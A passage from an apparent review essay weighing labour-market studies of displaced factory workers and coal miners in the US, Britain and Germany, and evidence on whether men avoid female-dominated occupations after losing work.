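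In a later American study, Hanson compared the commuting zones hit hardest by coal's decline between 1980 and 2019 with typical ones. Employment rates in the coal zones stayed lower for two decades or more and then partly caught up in the 2010s, but only after many younger people had left. Over the whole period he found almost no effect on Social Security payments, which include disability insurance. These payments are mostly retirement pensions, which could hide a rise in disability claims, and the claims may also have risen for a time and then fallen back. Supplemental Security Income, which goes to poor people who are old or disabled, did rise.

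Kraynak (2025), in *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Demand Shocks for Coal Country*, is more optimistic about the miners. He compared coal counties between 2007 and 2017 by how much the power plants they supplied had cut back. He concluded that many out-of-work miners appeared to have found new jobs within five to ten years, and that the effect on local unemployment was small. But he also found that fewer people were moving in and that poverty rose. The small effect on unemployment could also reflect miners who had stopped looking for work.

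### Little sign of retraining in Appalachia

Krause (2025), in *Adjusting to the Energy Transition*, looked for a rise in college enrollment in Appalachia, which would be expected if displaced miners were preparing for growing occupations. Coal employment there more than halved between 2011 and 2016. For each percentage point of local jobs lost with coal, government payments rose by $94 per resident by 2016. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, made up $64 of this. It pays medical bills but not rent, so it is a poor substitute for a wage. Part of the rise may also be due to people who claimed nothing moving away.

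Krause found no detectable change in enrolment, degrees or shorter certificates. Health courses, the largest category of certificates and two-year degrees, did not grow either. Most of the estimates are precise enough to rule out an increase comparable to the one in government payments. During the coal bust of the 1980s, by contrast, more teenagers in coal counties stayed in high school.

This result is weak evidence that men were reluctant to do women's work, although such reluctance would produce it. The figures cover everyone who studied locally, including women, who had no such reason to avoid nursing courses but did not enrol in noticeably larger numbers either. Money and distance could have stopped both sexes. The colleges may also have had no extra places, because their budgets did not grow. Krause doubts that this explains everything, because students did not shift from mining-related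 courses to others. The data also omit courses that carry no academic credit, such as training for a commercial driving licence, so they exclude miners who learned to drive lorries, which was probably the most likely switch.

### What a lower employment rate leaves open

All these studies measure differences between places, so they can miss effects that reach every place at once. Autor and colleagues calculated that Chinese competition eliminated about 1.5 million US factory jobs, assuming that jobs lost in exposed zones were not offset by gains elsewhere. If cheaper imported parts created jobs across the country, their comparison would not show them.

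The comparisons also lack data on job offers. Pay outside manufacturing is slight evidence that employers were not badly short of staff, but it is an average over hundreds of occupations. To see whether men avoid women's work, we would need to know which jobs were open to them and which they turned down.

The greatest difficulty is working out who is without a job. Suppose a factory in a town of 1,000 adults lays off six machinists, and a few years later six more people are out of work than before. They may be the machinists, at home hoping the factory will reopen. Or the machinists may have taken jobs at the supermarket and the delivery depot, leaving six school-leavers who would otherwise have got those jobs without work. In the second case every machinist changed occupation, and the identity explanation is wrong about all of them. The town's employment rate is the same in both cases, so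 telling them apart requires records of individual workers, such as those used in *Places versus People*, a later study of the same import shock.

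## Records that follow displaced factory workers and coal miners

American employers report each worker's pay to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance. The Census Bureau combines these reports into job histories, so researchers can check whether the machinists of a hard-hit town went to work at the supermarket or stopped working. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) linked the histories to census answers and tax forms and followed workers in 43 states from 2000, the year before China joined the World Trade Organization, to 2019.

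Their measure of exposure to Chinese imports and its instrument resemble those in the 2013 study of commuting zones, but the measure covers import growth from 2000 to 2007. They compare a zone whose exposure is one standard deviation (a common unit of spread) above average with an average zone. That difference in exposure is large enough that by 2019 it had eliminated about one in seven of the more exposed zone's factory jobs.

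### What became of the factory workers of 2000

Autor and colleagues looked at everyone aged 18 to 64 who had a factory job in 2000, whether or not they later lost it. By 2010, these workers' employment rate had fallen by about one percentage point more in the exposed zone than in the average zone. By 2019 most of that gap had closed, but the workers were in different jobs. The table shows the difference in 2019 per 10,000 of these workers who were still under 65.

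| Situation in 2019 | Exposed zone compared with average zone |
|---|---|
| Factory job in the same zone | 119 fewer |
| Job outside manufacturing in the same zone | 249 more |
| Job in another zone | 163 fewer |
| No recorded job | 33 more |

(The last row is what the other three leave over.)

The 2013 study could not show how many of the people who left the labour force in exposed places were laid-off machinists. The job histories give little support to the idea that most of them were, since far more factory workers moved into other local work than stopped working. Not all of the extra 249 are displaced machinists, though, because some would have left for a job in another zone if imports had not hit theirs.

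Movements in and out of work across the whole zone support the same conclusion. Moves from factory work into non-employment accounted for about a third of the fall in factory jobs in the first few years, but by 2019 their contribution was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the extra people who left employment in exposed zones had worked outside manufacturing, and Autor and colleagues attribute these exits to immigrants going home. White workers held 69 percent of factory jobs in 2000, and by 2019 fewer of them had moved into non-employment in exposed zones than in average ones.

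Part of the recovery may arise because the employment rate excludes people once they turn 65. A machinist who was 49 in 2000, lost his job in 2003 and never worked again lowers the rate in 2010, but by 2019 he is 68 and excluded. If older workers gave up on work more often than younger ones, the gap would shrink as they passed 65, even if none of them found a job.

Low-paid factory workers did worse than average. Those in the bottom third of the national pay distribution in 2000 lost a good deal of employment, while those in the top third had almost caught up by 2019. Employment fell twice as far among workers from low-premium industries (those that pay comparable workers less than other industries do) as among workers from high-premium ones, and only about half of that fall had reversed by 2019. Autor and colleagues conclude that there were "permanent falls in employment", although they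 also report that the average mostly recovered. That phrase fits the low-paid workers much better than the rest.

Like the regional studies, this one can't detect harm that reached factory workers everywhere. The records also show people as jobless if they became self-employed or moved to one of the seven states missing from the data. Tax forms suggest that the large majority of apparent exits from work were real, so this problem is probably small.

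Workers who found another job did not always find an equally good one. In 2000, 84 percent of factory workers were in high-premium industries, compared with 39 percent of other workers. Nearly two decades later, workers who had started in high-premium factories in exposed zones had regained their employment rate, but more of them were in low-premium industries outside manufacturing. Workers from the middle third of the pay distribution became more likely to fall into the bottom third and less likely to reach the top. Most of that lost progress was among people who had kept factory jobs in the same zone.

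For the identity explanation, the main gap in these results is that they show the employer's industry but not the worker's occupation. A hospital employs electricians and porters as well as nurses, so a former machinist on its payroll may not have moved into work usually done by women. Autor and colleagues split the net movement out of manufacturing by sex, education and ethnicity, and found no group in which it was unusually large. If women had moved easily into the growing services while men held back, the split by sex should have shown it. Native-born white and Black workers did move less than their numbers in factories would suggest, but that is not a difference between men and women.

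### Why the towns regained jobs

By 2019 the exposed zones had more than replaced their lost factory jobs. Relative to an average zone, they had lost factory jobs equal to 1.4% of their working-age population in 2000 and gained other jobs equal to 3.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came after 2010. Yet the share of working-age residents with a job was still about one percentage point lower than it would otherwise have been. By 2019 this estimate was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

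The number of jobs can rise while the employment rate falls if the population grows. Suppose a town has 1,000 working-age adults and 750 of them have jobs. If it adds 21 jobs and 42 adults, 771 people out of 1,042 are working, and the employment rate falls from 75 to 74 percent. Autor and colleagues estimate that the working-age population of the exposed zone grew by 3 to 5 percent relative to other zones, so these invented numbers are close to what happened.

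The new jobs went mainly to new workers. The largest group had been under 18 in 2000 and began to enter local service jobs in large numbers around 2010. The next largest group was adults with no recorded American job in 2000, many of them immigrants. Former factory workers' net movement into other local sectors equalled only 6 percent of the growth in jobs outside manufacturing.

More than half of the decline in factory employment came from young people not taking the factory jobs that earlier cohorts had taken, and all of that shortfall was among those without a college degree. A plant can shrink by not replacing a machinist who retires at 64, rather than by laying off one who is 45. The 18-year-old it would have hired then misses out on a job but isn't counted in displacement statistics.

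More than half of the job gains were in health and education, followed by shops and restaurants. Autor and colleagues suggest that the factory workers created some of the demand for these services. They stayed, grew old and qualified for federal pensions and Medicare (federal health insurance for older people), which brought outside money into the area. Hospitals and nursing homes hired immigrants and recent graduates, whose children then needed schools. The numbers of children and retired people grew faster in exposed zones, but the researchers offer this explanation as an idea for others to test.

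It is unclear why so few workers left. Possible reasons include family ties, cheap housing and similar trouble in the places they might have moved to.

Women took about three-quarters of the net new jobs, although men and women had lost nearly equal numbers of factory jobs. In the largest growing parts of retail, health care and schooling, women gained more than twice as many jobs as men. The identity explanation predicts this pattern, but college graduates accounted for more than 95 percent of the net gain, so many machinists would have lacked the qualifications. Also, by the time the hospitals were hiring, workers laid off in 2003 had usually been in other jobs for years or were close to retirement.

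Reluctance to do women's work could have had more effect on young men who would once have gone into factories. The 2019 study of shocks to men's jobs found that, in places exposed to those shocks, most young men without work were not studying either. Job histories begin with a person's first recorded job, so they leave out anyone who has never had one.

### American coal miners

Displaced coal miners fit the picture of the man who stops working better than displaced factory workers do. *Transitional Costs and the Decline of Coal* (Colmer, Krause and colleagues, 2025) uses tax records to identify all 218,000 people whose main earnings came from coal mining in at least one year between 2005 and 2021. Coal employment peaked at about 99,000 in 2011 and then fell by more than half in a decade, largely because natural gas became cheaper.

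Their main estimates cover 29,500 people born between 1955 and 1985 who worked roughly full time in coal every year from 2007 to 2011. The researchers compared them with 123,000 other full-time workers, most of whom had never worked in coal, and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, region, past pay, time with the employer and size of workplace. The adjustments matter because the two groups differed considerably. In 2011 the miners earned $92,000 on average in 2019 dollars, compared with about $77,000 in the other group, although only 7 percent of the miners had a college degree, compared with 38 percent. About 96 percent of the miners were men.

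Between 2012 and 2019, the miners earned a total of 1.6 times their former annual pay less than similar workers, or about $147,000 less for a miner who had averaged $92,000 a year. They had 0.37 fewer years with any earnings than similar workers; the whole sample averaged 7.45 such years out of eight. In the years they worked, they earned 17 percent less.

Lost years of work account for only about a quarter of the total loss, since 0.37 years at normal pay is worth roughly 0.4 of the 1.6. The rest is lower pay. Pay dropped sharply in 2012, while the shortfall in years of work was small at first and grew throughout the decade. This gradual growth is not strong evidence for or against the idea that miners mostly refused other work as soon as they were laid off. Such refusals might have caused a large gap in employment early on, but the layoffs were spread over many years.

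Miners spent about 0.7 more years than the comparison group in the industry where they had worked in 2011 (mining, including oil, gas and quarrying), mostly at a different firm, and 1.1 fewer years working in other industries. They earned 12 to 16 percent less per year than similar workers in mining and about 30 percent less outside it. Losses outside mining were similar for those who worked in their home zone (30 percent) and those who worked in another zone (34 percent).

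Colmer and colleagues also looked at everyone born in those years who had ever worked mainly in coal, and identified what each person did most often in their other years. For 33 percent it was having no recorded pay, for 10 percent construction, for 9 percent manufacturing and for 6 percent other mining. They do not list health care separately.

The 33 percent is not the share of miners who stopped working. It includes young people's years before they entered the mines. It also includes a miner who spent three years out of work, two in construction and two driving a lorry, and so worked in four of those seven years. The estimate of 0.37 years is the better guide to the effect of coal's decline because it allows for the time that similar workers spend without a job.

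Disability payments rose. The researchers could not observe disability insurance, so they counted the years in which a person received any Social Security payment, including retirement and survivor's pensions. Miners had 0.37 more such years than similar workers, and over each span of years the increase almost exactly matched the shortfall in years of work. For those born in 1960 or later, the increase was 0.20 years, more than the sample's average of 0.14. Most of that must be disability insurance, because these workers were too young to draw a retirement pension by 2019. A rise of this kind could easily go unnoticed in Hanson's totals for whole coal zones.

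These payments replaced only about an eighth of the income the miners lost. Households' Social Security income rose by the equivalent of 0.08 years of the miners' former pay, and their withdrawals from pensions and retirement accounts rose by another 0.14 years.

The losses differed a great deal between groups of miners.

| Group | Years of work lost, 2012–2019 | Years of former pay lost |
|---|---|---|
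| Aged 26–35 in 2011 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Aged 36–45 | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Aged 46–56 | 0.61 | 1.4 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.92 | 2.1 |
| High-school diploma | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Some college or more | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| Eastern states | 0.45 | 1.7 |
| Western states | 0.07 | 1.2 |

The western figure for years of work could be due to chance. Older miners were more likely to stop working, while younger ones kept working and lost more pay relative to similar workers elsewhere, partly because those workers were getting raises. Miners who still lived in their birth county lost more work than others (0.47 years compared with 0.33) but about the same amount of pay.

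### British miners and German power workers

The British coal industry shrank faster and further. More than 200,000 miners, almost 90 percent of the workforce, lost their jobs between 1980 and 1994. *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022), an early version of a 2024 article, follows 2,152 miners who were aged 25 to 55 when they left a mine for the last time, between 1979 and 1995. Its data come from an annual survey of employers that covers one worker in a hundred. The paper compares each miner with a manual worker in manufacturing matched on age, pay, hours and location.

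A year after losing their jobs, the miners earned 80 to 90 percent less than the matched workers, and fifteen years later they still earned 20 to 30 percent less. Miners who found another job earned about 40 percent less at first and 20 percent less after fifteen years. Over the whole period the loss was worth four to six years of former pay, with later years discounted at 5 percent. Rud and colleagues believe these are the largest losses estimated in research on displacement.

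If miners with jobs earned 40 percent less in the first year and the average miner earned 90 percent less, only about one miner in six can have had recorded earnings that year.

Some of the others may have been working for themselves. The survey covers only people whose employers deduct tax from their wages, so it leaves out the self-employed and some very low-paid jobs. A miner who set up as a builder would appear to earn nothing. To limit this problem, Rud and colleagues repeated the calculation for miners who reappeared with a wage within four years, and the first-year loss was still 80 percent. Other researchers have found that treating the self-employed as having no earnings makes little difference in British and Swedish data on displaced workers, but nobody has checked this for the miners.

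Lower wages account for about two-thirds of the fifteen-year loss and lack of work for one-third, even when everyone missing from the survey is counted as earning nothing. The usual accounts of the coalfields suggest a larger share for lack of work. *Life after mining* (Fieldhouse and Hollywood, 1999) followed the miners of 1981 in England and Wales to 1991. Rud and colleagues report that only about 30 percent had a job, compared with an average of 50 percent, and that around half said they were permanently sick or had retired early. Beatty and Fothergill tried to measure this "hidden unemployment" from benefit claims, whereas *Life after mining* found it in records of the miners themselves.

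The two results may differ because Fieldhouse and Hollywood did not limit their sample to miners who were under 56 when they lost their jobs. Their finding also reflects how the men described themselves more than whether they would have accepted a job. A man of 58 with damaged lungs might well call himself permanently sick even if he would have taken one.

Germany's coal phase-out has caused much smaller losses so far. In 2016 the government ordered five plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal, to close one after another by 2019, but a law supporting the affected workers came only in 2020. *Earnings lost in the green transition* (Triantafyllou, 2026) studies the years in between, before that support existed. It compares electricity and mining workers with people in other industries, before and after the policy debate began, in districts that depended on coal-fired power and districts that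 did not.

Affected workers' annual earnings fell 8.6 percent, their days in work fell 5.4 percent, and they became 1.2 percentage points more likely to move into unemployment. Almost all of the effect was among electricity workers rather than miners. Workers who left a closing plant tended to move to another employer in the same industry and district, often a greener one that paid less. These moves happened mainly where wind, solar and other green technology was already common.

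Triantafyllou did not study whether these workers saw the new job as the same kind of work. An electrician who moves from a coal plant to a solar company takes a pay cut but can keep his trade. A coalface worker in Durham had no similar option in 1993, when almost every pit in the country had closed.

### Why coal differs from manufacturing

Some of the difference comes from whom the studies follow. The American estimates average over everyone who had a factory job in 2000, including the many who kept it, while the British estimates cover only miners who left the industry. If an import shock cost one of ten equally paid machinists his whole income and the other nine lost nothing, the average loss would be 10 percent.

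A fairer comparison is with a 2014 study by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Song, which followed individual American workers in industries with different levels of exposure to Chinese competition. As Colmer and colleagues summarise it, workers at the 75th percentile of exposure lost nearly half a year's pay relative to those at the 25th, but no years of employment. The American miners lost more than three times as much pay, and lost work as well. The shocks still differ in size, but the coal miners do seem to have fared worse.

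Colmer and colleagues think the main reason is mismatched skills. Running a longwall mining machine is a valuable skill, but few employers outside mining need it. This would explain why miners lost less pay when they stayed in mining than when they left, and why moving to another zone did not help. But if the loss came from experience that no other employer wanted, older miners should have lost the most pay. Those aged 26 to 35 earned 25 percent less per year of work than similar workers, while those aged 46 to 56 earned only 12 percent less. Older miners with the worst prospects may have stopped working, which would make the average loss among the rest look smaller, so the age pattern does not refute the skills explanation, but it leaves room for others.

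Coal jobs are concentrated in places with few other employers. In the most coal-dependent 5 percent of American mining counties, coal provided at least 227 of every 1,000 jobs in 2011. When a mine there closes, its workers compete with each other for the same few openings while local shops lose customers. Adjusting for how close each miner lived to other coal-dependent areas reduces the estimated loss of earnings from 1.6 to 1.0 years of pay, and the loss of work from 0.37 to 0.21 years. The surrounding region therefore seems to account for more than a third of both losses.

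Isolation explains lost work better than lost pay. Miners who moved away earned no more than those who stayed, though they should have if distance from good jobs were the whole problem. This comparison should overstate the benefit of moving, because people usually move when they have found something better than they can get at home.

Miners had more to lose because mining paid them well above what men without degrees earned elsewhere. Rud and colleagues point out that some of that extra pay may have been compensation for danger or the result of strong unions. A miner who moves to an ordinary job loses the extra pay even if all his skills transfer. If part of it was compensation for danger, the fall in pay overstates his loss, because the new job is safer.

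High former pay explains large earnings losses well but non-employment poorly. The acceptance rule compares the wage on offer with b (the value of not working) plus c (the identity cost), regardless of the old wage. A miner who could earn $64,000 outside mining, 30 percent less than before, would gain by taking the job unless not working was worth nearly as much to him. His old wage matters only if it changes b, as it can when benefits rise with past earnings, or c, if he feels that a large pay cut diminishes him.

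A typical care aide earns less than two-fifths of the average miner's former pay, and construction work pays nearly twice as much as aide work. Pay alone would be reason enough for a miner to turn down a care job while he looked for construction work, even if he had no concern about doing women's work.

Miners' years on Social Security closely match their years out of work. Benefits may have drawn them out of the labour force, but it is equally possible that men who could find no work applied for whatever they could get, or that men in poor health stopped working once the pay fell, as in the coal bust of the 1980s. American disability benefits rise with past earnings, so a former miner's benefit is likely to be higher than a former shop assistant's. But the same programme was open to factory workers, most of whom went on working. Benefits may have made it easier for miners, particularly older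 ones, to stop working, but they may not be the reason coal differs.

**Identity.** None of these datasets measures identity, or even records which jobs people turned down. Miners may have tended to stay in mining because being a miner mattered to them in itself, or because a loss of 12 to 16 percent was better than one of 30 percent. Men still living in their county of birth lost more work, which could reflect attachment to a community that respects miners or an inability to sell their homes.

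Identity could explain why coal differs only if it also mattered more to miners than to machinists. The mix of men and women probably explains little. Mining is almost entirely male, while women held about a third of American factory jobs in 2000 and could move into care work without taking jobs associated with the other sex. But the results split by sex showed no unusually large movement of women out of manufacturing.

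The pay figures can also hide the effects of identity. If some miners refused the worst-paid jobs because they found them degrading, the average would leave out those jobs, and the 30 percent loss would understate how badly the available jobs paid.

The evidence best fits a combination of lost pay premiums, skills that other employers did not want and too few jobs nearby, with age, health and benefits determining who stopped working. Identity may add to any of these, but the difference between coal and manufacturing can be explained without it.

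### What changing occupation costs

Displaced workers who switch industries or occupations lose more earnings than those who find the same kind of job again, according to three studies cited by Rud and colleagues (Neal 1995; Huckfeldt 2022; Braxton and Taska 2022). Huckfeldt found that people who lost their jobs in a recession and then changed occupation earned 42 percent less in the first year and were still 10 to 15 percent behind a decade later.

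Not all of that loss is due to switching. People often switch because nobody in their old occupation would hire them, and those workers might have earned less wherever they went. Still, a laid-off machinist who sees how badly colleagues did after changing trades may reasonably hold out for another machinist's job.

How long it makes sense for a displaced worker to hold out for his old job depends on how likely it is to return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he earned $30 an hour, can get $21 in another occupation, and values not working at $13. He is ten years from retirement and believes he cannot go back once he switches. The example includes no identity cost.

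- If he switches now, he gets $21 an hour for ten years.
- If he waits two years and the old job returns, he averages $26.60 over the ten years.
- If he waits two years, the job does not return and he then switches, he averages $19.40.

Waiting is the better choice if the chance of the job returning is more than about 22 percent. It may be sensible after an ordinary recession, since some factories rehire. After a mine has closed permanently, the chance is close to zero, and the worker loses $8 for each hour he could have worked during the two years he waits.

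Katz attributed this kind of waiting to men's ideas of who they are. But a man will also wait if he thinks the mine has a one in four chance of reopening when the real chance is one in fifty. He would switch occupations if he knew the true odds, whereas a man who could not bear to be anything but a miner would not.

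## Work histories and surveys of people who cross into differently coded jobs

The records of factory workers and miners give the employer's industry but not the worker's occupation. The US Census Bureau's Survey of Income and Program Participation tracks the same people's occupations over several years. Yavorsky and Dill used its data for 2004 to 2013 to follow men who left male-dominated or mixed occupations for another job. Men who had been unemployed between jobs were significantly more likely to enter a female-dominated occupation than those who moved straight from one job to the next.

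### Unemployed men who took women's jobs

Yavorsky and Dill concluded that unpaid bills can push men who have lost a job to consider work they had ignored before, according to UNC Charlotte's *Unemployment encourages men to seek traditionally female jobs*. Their competing hypothesis was that these men, already stigmatised by unemployment, might "hunker down" and refuse a further blow to their masculinity.

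However, the comparison covers only men who found a job, so it leaves out any who held out and were still without work. Of the factory workers displaced between 2023 and 2025, 69 percent were back in work in January 2026. If the same share of Yavorsky and Dill's unemployed men had found jobs, the proportion of all these men who crossed into female-dominated work would be almost a third lower than the proportion among those who found jobs. The difference from men who never stopped working would then be smaller, and might disappear.

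Unemployed men can enter women's work at a higher rate than employed men while minding it just as much. An employed man compares an offer with his present wage, while an unemployed man compares it with b, the value of not working, which is usually much lower. More offers are therefore good enough for the unemployed man, even after he subtracts the same identity cost.

Men who crossed into female-dominated occupations earned on average 4 percent more than in their previous job, and the prestige of their occupation rose. Men who went back to male-dominated or mixed occupations had the same pay and prestige as before, or less. Selection can produce this result even if the two kinds of job pay the same, so it does not show that a laid-off machinist would gain by crossing.

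Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of men used to earn $20 an hour, and that half of their new offers pay $17 and half pay $21, in warehouses and offices alike. They will take a warehouse job at $17, but they want at least $20 for an office job because they see it as women's work. Those who go to warehouses average $19, 5 percent less than before, while those who go to offices all earn $21, 5 percent more. The gain exists only because the men turned down the $17 office jobs, so a machinist who took the first office job he was offered could not expect it.

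Yavorsky and Dill suggest that some men may take a female-dominated job only if it offers more pay or prestige, and that employers may value these men's earlier experience. Either way, the 4 percent describes the men who moved and is a poor forecast for those who didn't.

Many of the men moved from manual jobs into entry-level office work, which Yavorsky thought might be more secure. That now looks doubtful, because the US government forecasts larger job losses by 2035 in office and administrative support than in any other occupational group. Home care jobs are growing, but moving into them is a different sort of change.

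### Men who soon leave again

Yavorsky cautioned that the data cover too short a period to show how long the men stayed. Margarita Torre, a sociologist at Carlos III University in Madrid, had studied this question using American work histories from 1979 to 2006, and summarised her results for the LSE Business Review. About eight in ten men in female-dominated occupations had come from some other kind of work. When these newcomers next changed jobs, only a quarter stayed in female-dominated work, and Torre calls the rest "stopgappers".

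Men left nearly every female-dominated occupation, but especially elementary teaching, social work, health technology, sales, kitchen work and housekeeping. Leaving was more common in low-status jobs, which matters for displaced workers because those are mostly the jobs open to a machinist or miner without a degree. Counts of men in the higher-status jobs can overstate how many crossed into women's work. In 2000, about 40 percent of men in high-status female-dominated positions were in occupations, such as health-service management, that had not been female-dominated in 1980, and some of these men may have entered before that changed.

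Torre attributes the departures to pressure on men to be ambitious and competitive, which she thinks is stronger in low-status jobs. Her results held after she adjusted for age, education, family status, job tenure and past unemployment, but she does not list pay among the adjustments, so a man who leaves kitchen work for a warehouse may be doing so for better pay. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs showed in 1989 that women left male-dominated occupations in much the same way. Torre argues that women leave because they are shut out, while female colleagues usually welcome men. Work histories do not record why people leave, so they cannot confirm this.

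The same limit applies to her claim that "some men would rather endure unemployment" than take a relatively well-paid women's job, which the news article *Women's Gains in the Work Force Conceal a Problem* also quotes. The histories record the jobs men took and left, but not the ones they refused.

### Norms that sons inherit

If men avoid nursing because of what they learned about men's work, men who learned different things should behave differently in the same labour market. Irmert (2026), in *Bound by Tradition*, tested this on people born in the country where they live to at least one foreign-born parent. For example, about 20 percent of nurses in Italy are men, compared with under 5 percent in Poland. Two men born and living in the same country, one with Italian parents and one with Polish parents, face the same wages, hours and training requirements. If the man of Polish descent is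 less likely to be a nurse, his family's ideas about nursing are a plausible reason.

Irmert made the comparison across 130 occupations for 9,499 men in a survey of 39 European countries, and across 43 broader occupations for 99,486 men in Swedish administrative records. For every additional ten percentage points in women's share of an occupation in the ancestral country, men were about 4 percent less likely to work in it in the European data and about 7 percent less likely in Sweden. She found no effect for women in the European data, but in Sweden women were slightly less likely to hold jobs that were female-dominated in the ancestral country.

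At the European rate, the man of Polish descent would be about 6 percent less likely to be a nurse than the man of Italian descent.

The effect is small, but the method captures only the part of the norm that differs between countries. If parents in every country taught their sons that nursing was for women, there would be no difference to measure. Truck driving has a similar mix of men and women in almost every country, as does primary teaching, so these jobs contribute little to the estimate, however strongly they are coded as male or female.

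Fathers may also pass on beliefs about pay or a place in the family trade, but when Irmert adjusted for wages in the ancestral country and for parents' occupations, the results hardly changed. *Gender discrimination in hiring* found that Swedish employers replied less often to men applying for female-dominated jobs. Such general prejudice cannot explain the gap either, because both men would face it.

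The effect was concentrated in occupations where women held more than 70 percent of the jobs, and it was stronger among men without degrees. Men with degrees showed no clear effect in the European data and a smaller one in Sweden. This fits the idea that the men most exposed to factory closures are also the most reluctant to cross, but Irmert studied careers in general, not what people did after losing a job. Men who avoid nursing because of their parents may be content in other work, such as electrical work.

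She then ran a survey experiment with about 1,000 adults each in Poland and Italy to see how people judge those who cross. Respondents read profiles of men and women working as nurses, engineers or sales assistants, with age, education and hobbies assigned at random. They rated how ambitious and competent each person seemed, whether the person's parents would be proud, and how well the person suited the workplace.

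| Male nurses rated against female nurses, in standard deviations | Poland | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Aspiration (ambition, prestige, competence, parents' pride) | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Fit with the job | −0.13 | no clear gap |
| Aspiration, as respondents think others would rate it | −0.17 | no clear gap |
| Fit, as respondents think others would rate it | −0.15 | no clear gap |

Female engineers in Italy, where they are rare, got slightly better ratings than male engineers, although respondents expected other people to consider the women a worse fit. Male nurses in Poland were rated modestly lower than female nurses. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a male nurse would be higher than one of a female nurse about 46 times in 100.

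Poland and Italy differ in many ways besides the mix of men and women in nursing, so comparing them cannot show that this mix determines the size of the penalty. Nursing is also skilled and, in both countries, paid well above the median wage. Lund University's *Why do not more men enter pink-collar jobs?* calls stigma "an important barrier". The experiment supports the claim that a stigma exists but doesn't measure how many men it keeps out of these jobs.

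### When a suitable job turns out to be women's work

Eileen Suh's doctoral dissertation, *How men's responses to gender-atypical jobs entrench occupational segregation* (2024), opens with a story about a student in the medical field whose adviser described a career with close patient care, room to specialise and strong job growth. He was keen until he heard that the job was nurse practitioner. In six studies with 4,914 participants, Suh tested whether men react this way more than women do.

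One study reanalysed a survey in which 1,327 Swedish high-school students rated their interest in college subjects. In another, undergraduates received made-up feedback that an occupation, described as either feminine or masculine, matched their preferences. Suh repeated this experiment with unemployed job seekers. She also tested jobs that could be framed either way, both familiar ones such as executive secretary and new ones such as AI ethicist. In all of these studies, associating a subject or job with the other sex reduced men's interest more than women's, and the difference remained after she adjusted for economic factors such as expected salary.

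Suh attributes the difference to men's greater sensitivity to the respect that a job's masculinity or femininity brings. She expected men, as a result, to have a lower opinion of feminine jobs and to worry more about their social image. In her last study, men became more interested in a traditionally feminine job after she affirmed that it commands esteem and respect.

PHI, the care-jobs organisation, hoped that higher pay would bring prestige to home care. Suh's result suggests that employers could also try to raise its prestige directly. That may be difficult, since Alexia Delfino found in a recruitment experiment that making a female-dominated job look as if more men did it was not enough to attract more male applicants.

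Losing interest in an occupation had no consequences for participants, and stating interest is very different from accepting a job. The unemployed job seekers are the most relevant group here, but they too were only reacting to a description.

### Falling behind other people's pay

A job's status depends partly on how it is coded and partly on what it pays compared with other jobs. Wu (2022) studied relative pay in *Wage Inequality and the Rise in Labor Force Exit*, which covers American men aged 25 to 54 without a four-year degree between 1980 and 2019. She calculated how many left the labour force in an average month, by state and by five broad groups of occupations. Over those years, the typical man's earnings in this group fell from 104 percent to 69 percent of the average for all workers in that age range.

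Wu found that the monthly exit rate was 0.12 percentage points lower when pay in a man's own occupation group was 10 percent higher, and 0.13 points higher when average pay in his state was 10 percent higher. So if everyone's pay rises by the same proportion, about as many men leave as before. She calculates that the fall in relative pay accounts for 44 percent of the rise in exits. Of those 44 points, 18 come from the drop in these men's own real pay and 26 from the growth in everyone else's pay.

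In her model, workers can't change occupation or move elsewhere, and choose only whether to stay in the labour force. The model therefore can't show whether the men who left had avoided differently coded jobs. Relative pay wouldn't give them a reason to avoid such jobs, since a care job and a warehouse job at the same wage give a man the same pay rank.

Wu proposes status as the reason exits are linked to other people's pay, but she doesn't measure it. A rival explanation is that computers raised engineers' pay while removing blue-collar vacancies. Men would then have left because there was less work for them, not because engineers earned more. Wu adjusts for job losses and unemployment in each state and occupation group. She also repeats the analysis using pay in other states to predict pay in each state, which removes purely local shocks. The estimates then roughly double, and others' pay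 still counts about as much as a man's own. But this method can't remove the effect of computers, because they changed work across the whole country.

Some details support the status explanation. Men's exits tracked the average pay of men closely and that of women only weakly, as one would expect if men compare themselves mainly with other men. But this pattern could also arise because men compete mainly with other men for jobs. Other details are hard to reconcile with a general theory of status. Wu found the link between exits and others' pay among White men but not among Black or Hispanic men. The link was also strongest among men aged 25 to 34, who have had the least time to get used to a standing they might lose.

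Marriage may explain part of the link between men's relative pay and whether they work. The link weakened when Wu looked at single and married men separately, as it would if falling relative pay worked partly by leaving more men single. Binder and Bound suggested that single men have less reason to work. In that case, relative pay matters because it affects a man's marriage prospects, whether or not he feels humiliated at work.

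Men's own pay accounts for the differences in exit rates between occupations. Exit rates rose fastest in middle-skill jobs such as production and construction, where men's own pay also did badly. Other people's pay can't explain why machinists left more often than managers, because everyone in a state is compared with the same average. Wu's estimates are good evidence that rising real wages alone may not bring men back to work, but weaker evidence that lost status is the reason.

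### The stigma of having no work

Other people's disapproval can also push a man towards a job he dislikes, if they think worse of the unemployed than of male care aides. Retirement can help measure the effect of disapproval of unemployment, because retired people are no longer expected to work. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, followed Germans from working life into retirement. When an unemployed person retires, their free time stays about the same and their income is usually similar. If their life satisfaction jumps, the change in what society expects of them is a likely cause.

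Unemployed people's life satisfaction rose by around 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale when they retired, about twice the gain that newlyweds report, according to a summary by the journalist Catherine Rampell quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014). People who retired from a job were, on average, as satisfied as before. Hetschko and colleagues report that the gain was larger when retirement was outside the person's control, and larger for men than for women. They add in VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier* that retirement restores satisfaction to its level before the last spell of unemployment.

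Retirement also ends the job search, the rejections and the fear of never finding work. Knabe and Rätzel found that past unemployment continues to hurt people who are back in work mainly by making them afraid of losing their job again, so relief from fear could raise satisfaction with no change in norms. The evidence on mood fits the norms explanation better. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2021) conclude in *Happiness, Work, and Identity* that unemployment lowers people's satisfaction with their lives but mostly leaves their day-to-day feelings unchanged. Someone whose days are tolerable but who judges his life a failure by the usual standard might answer that way.

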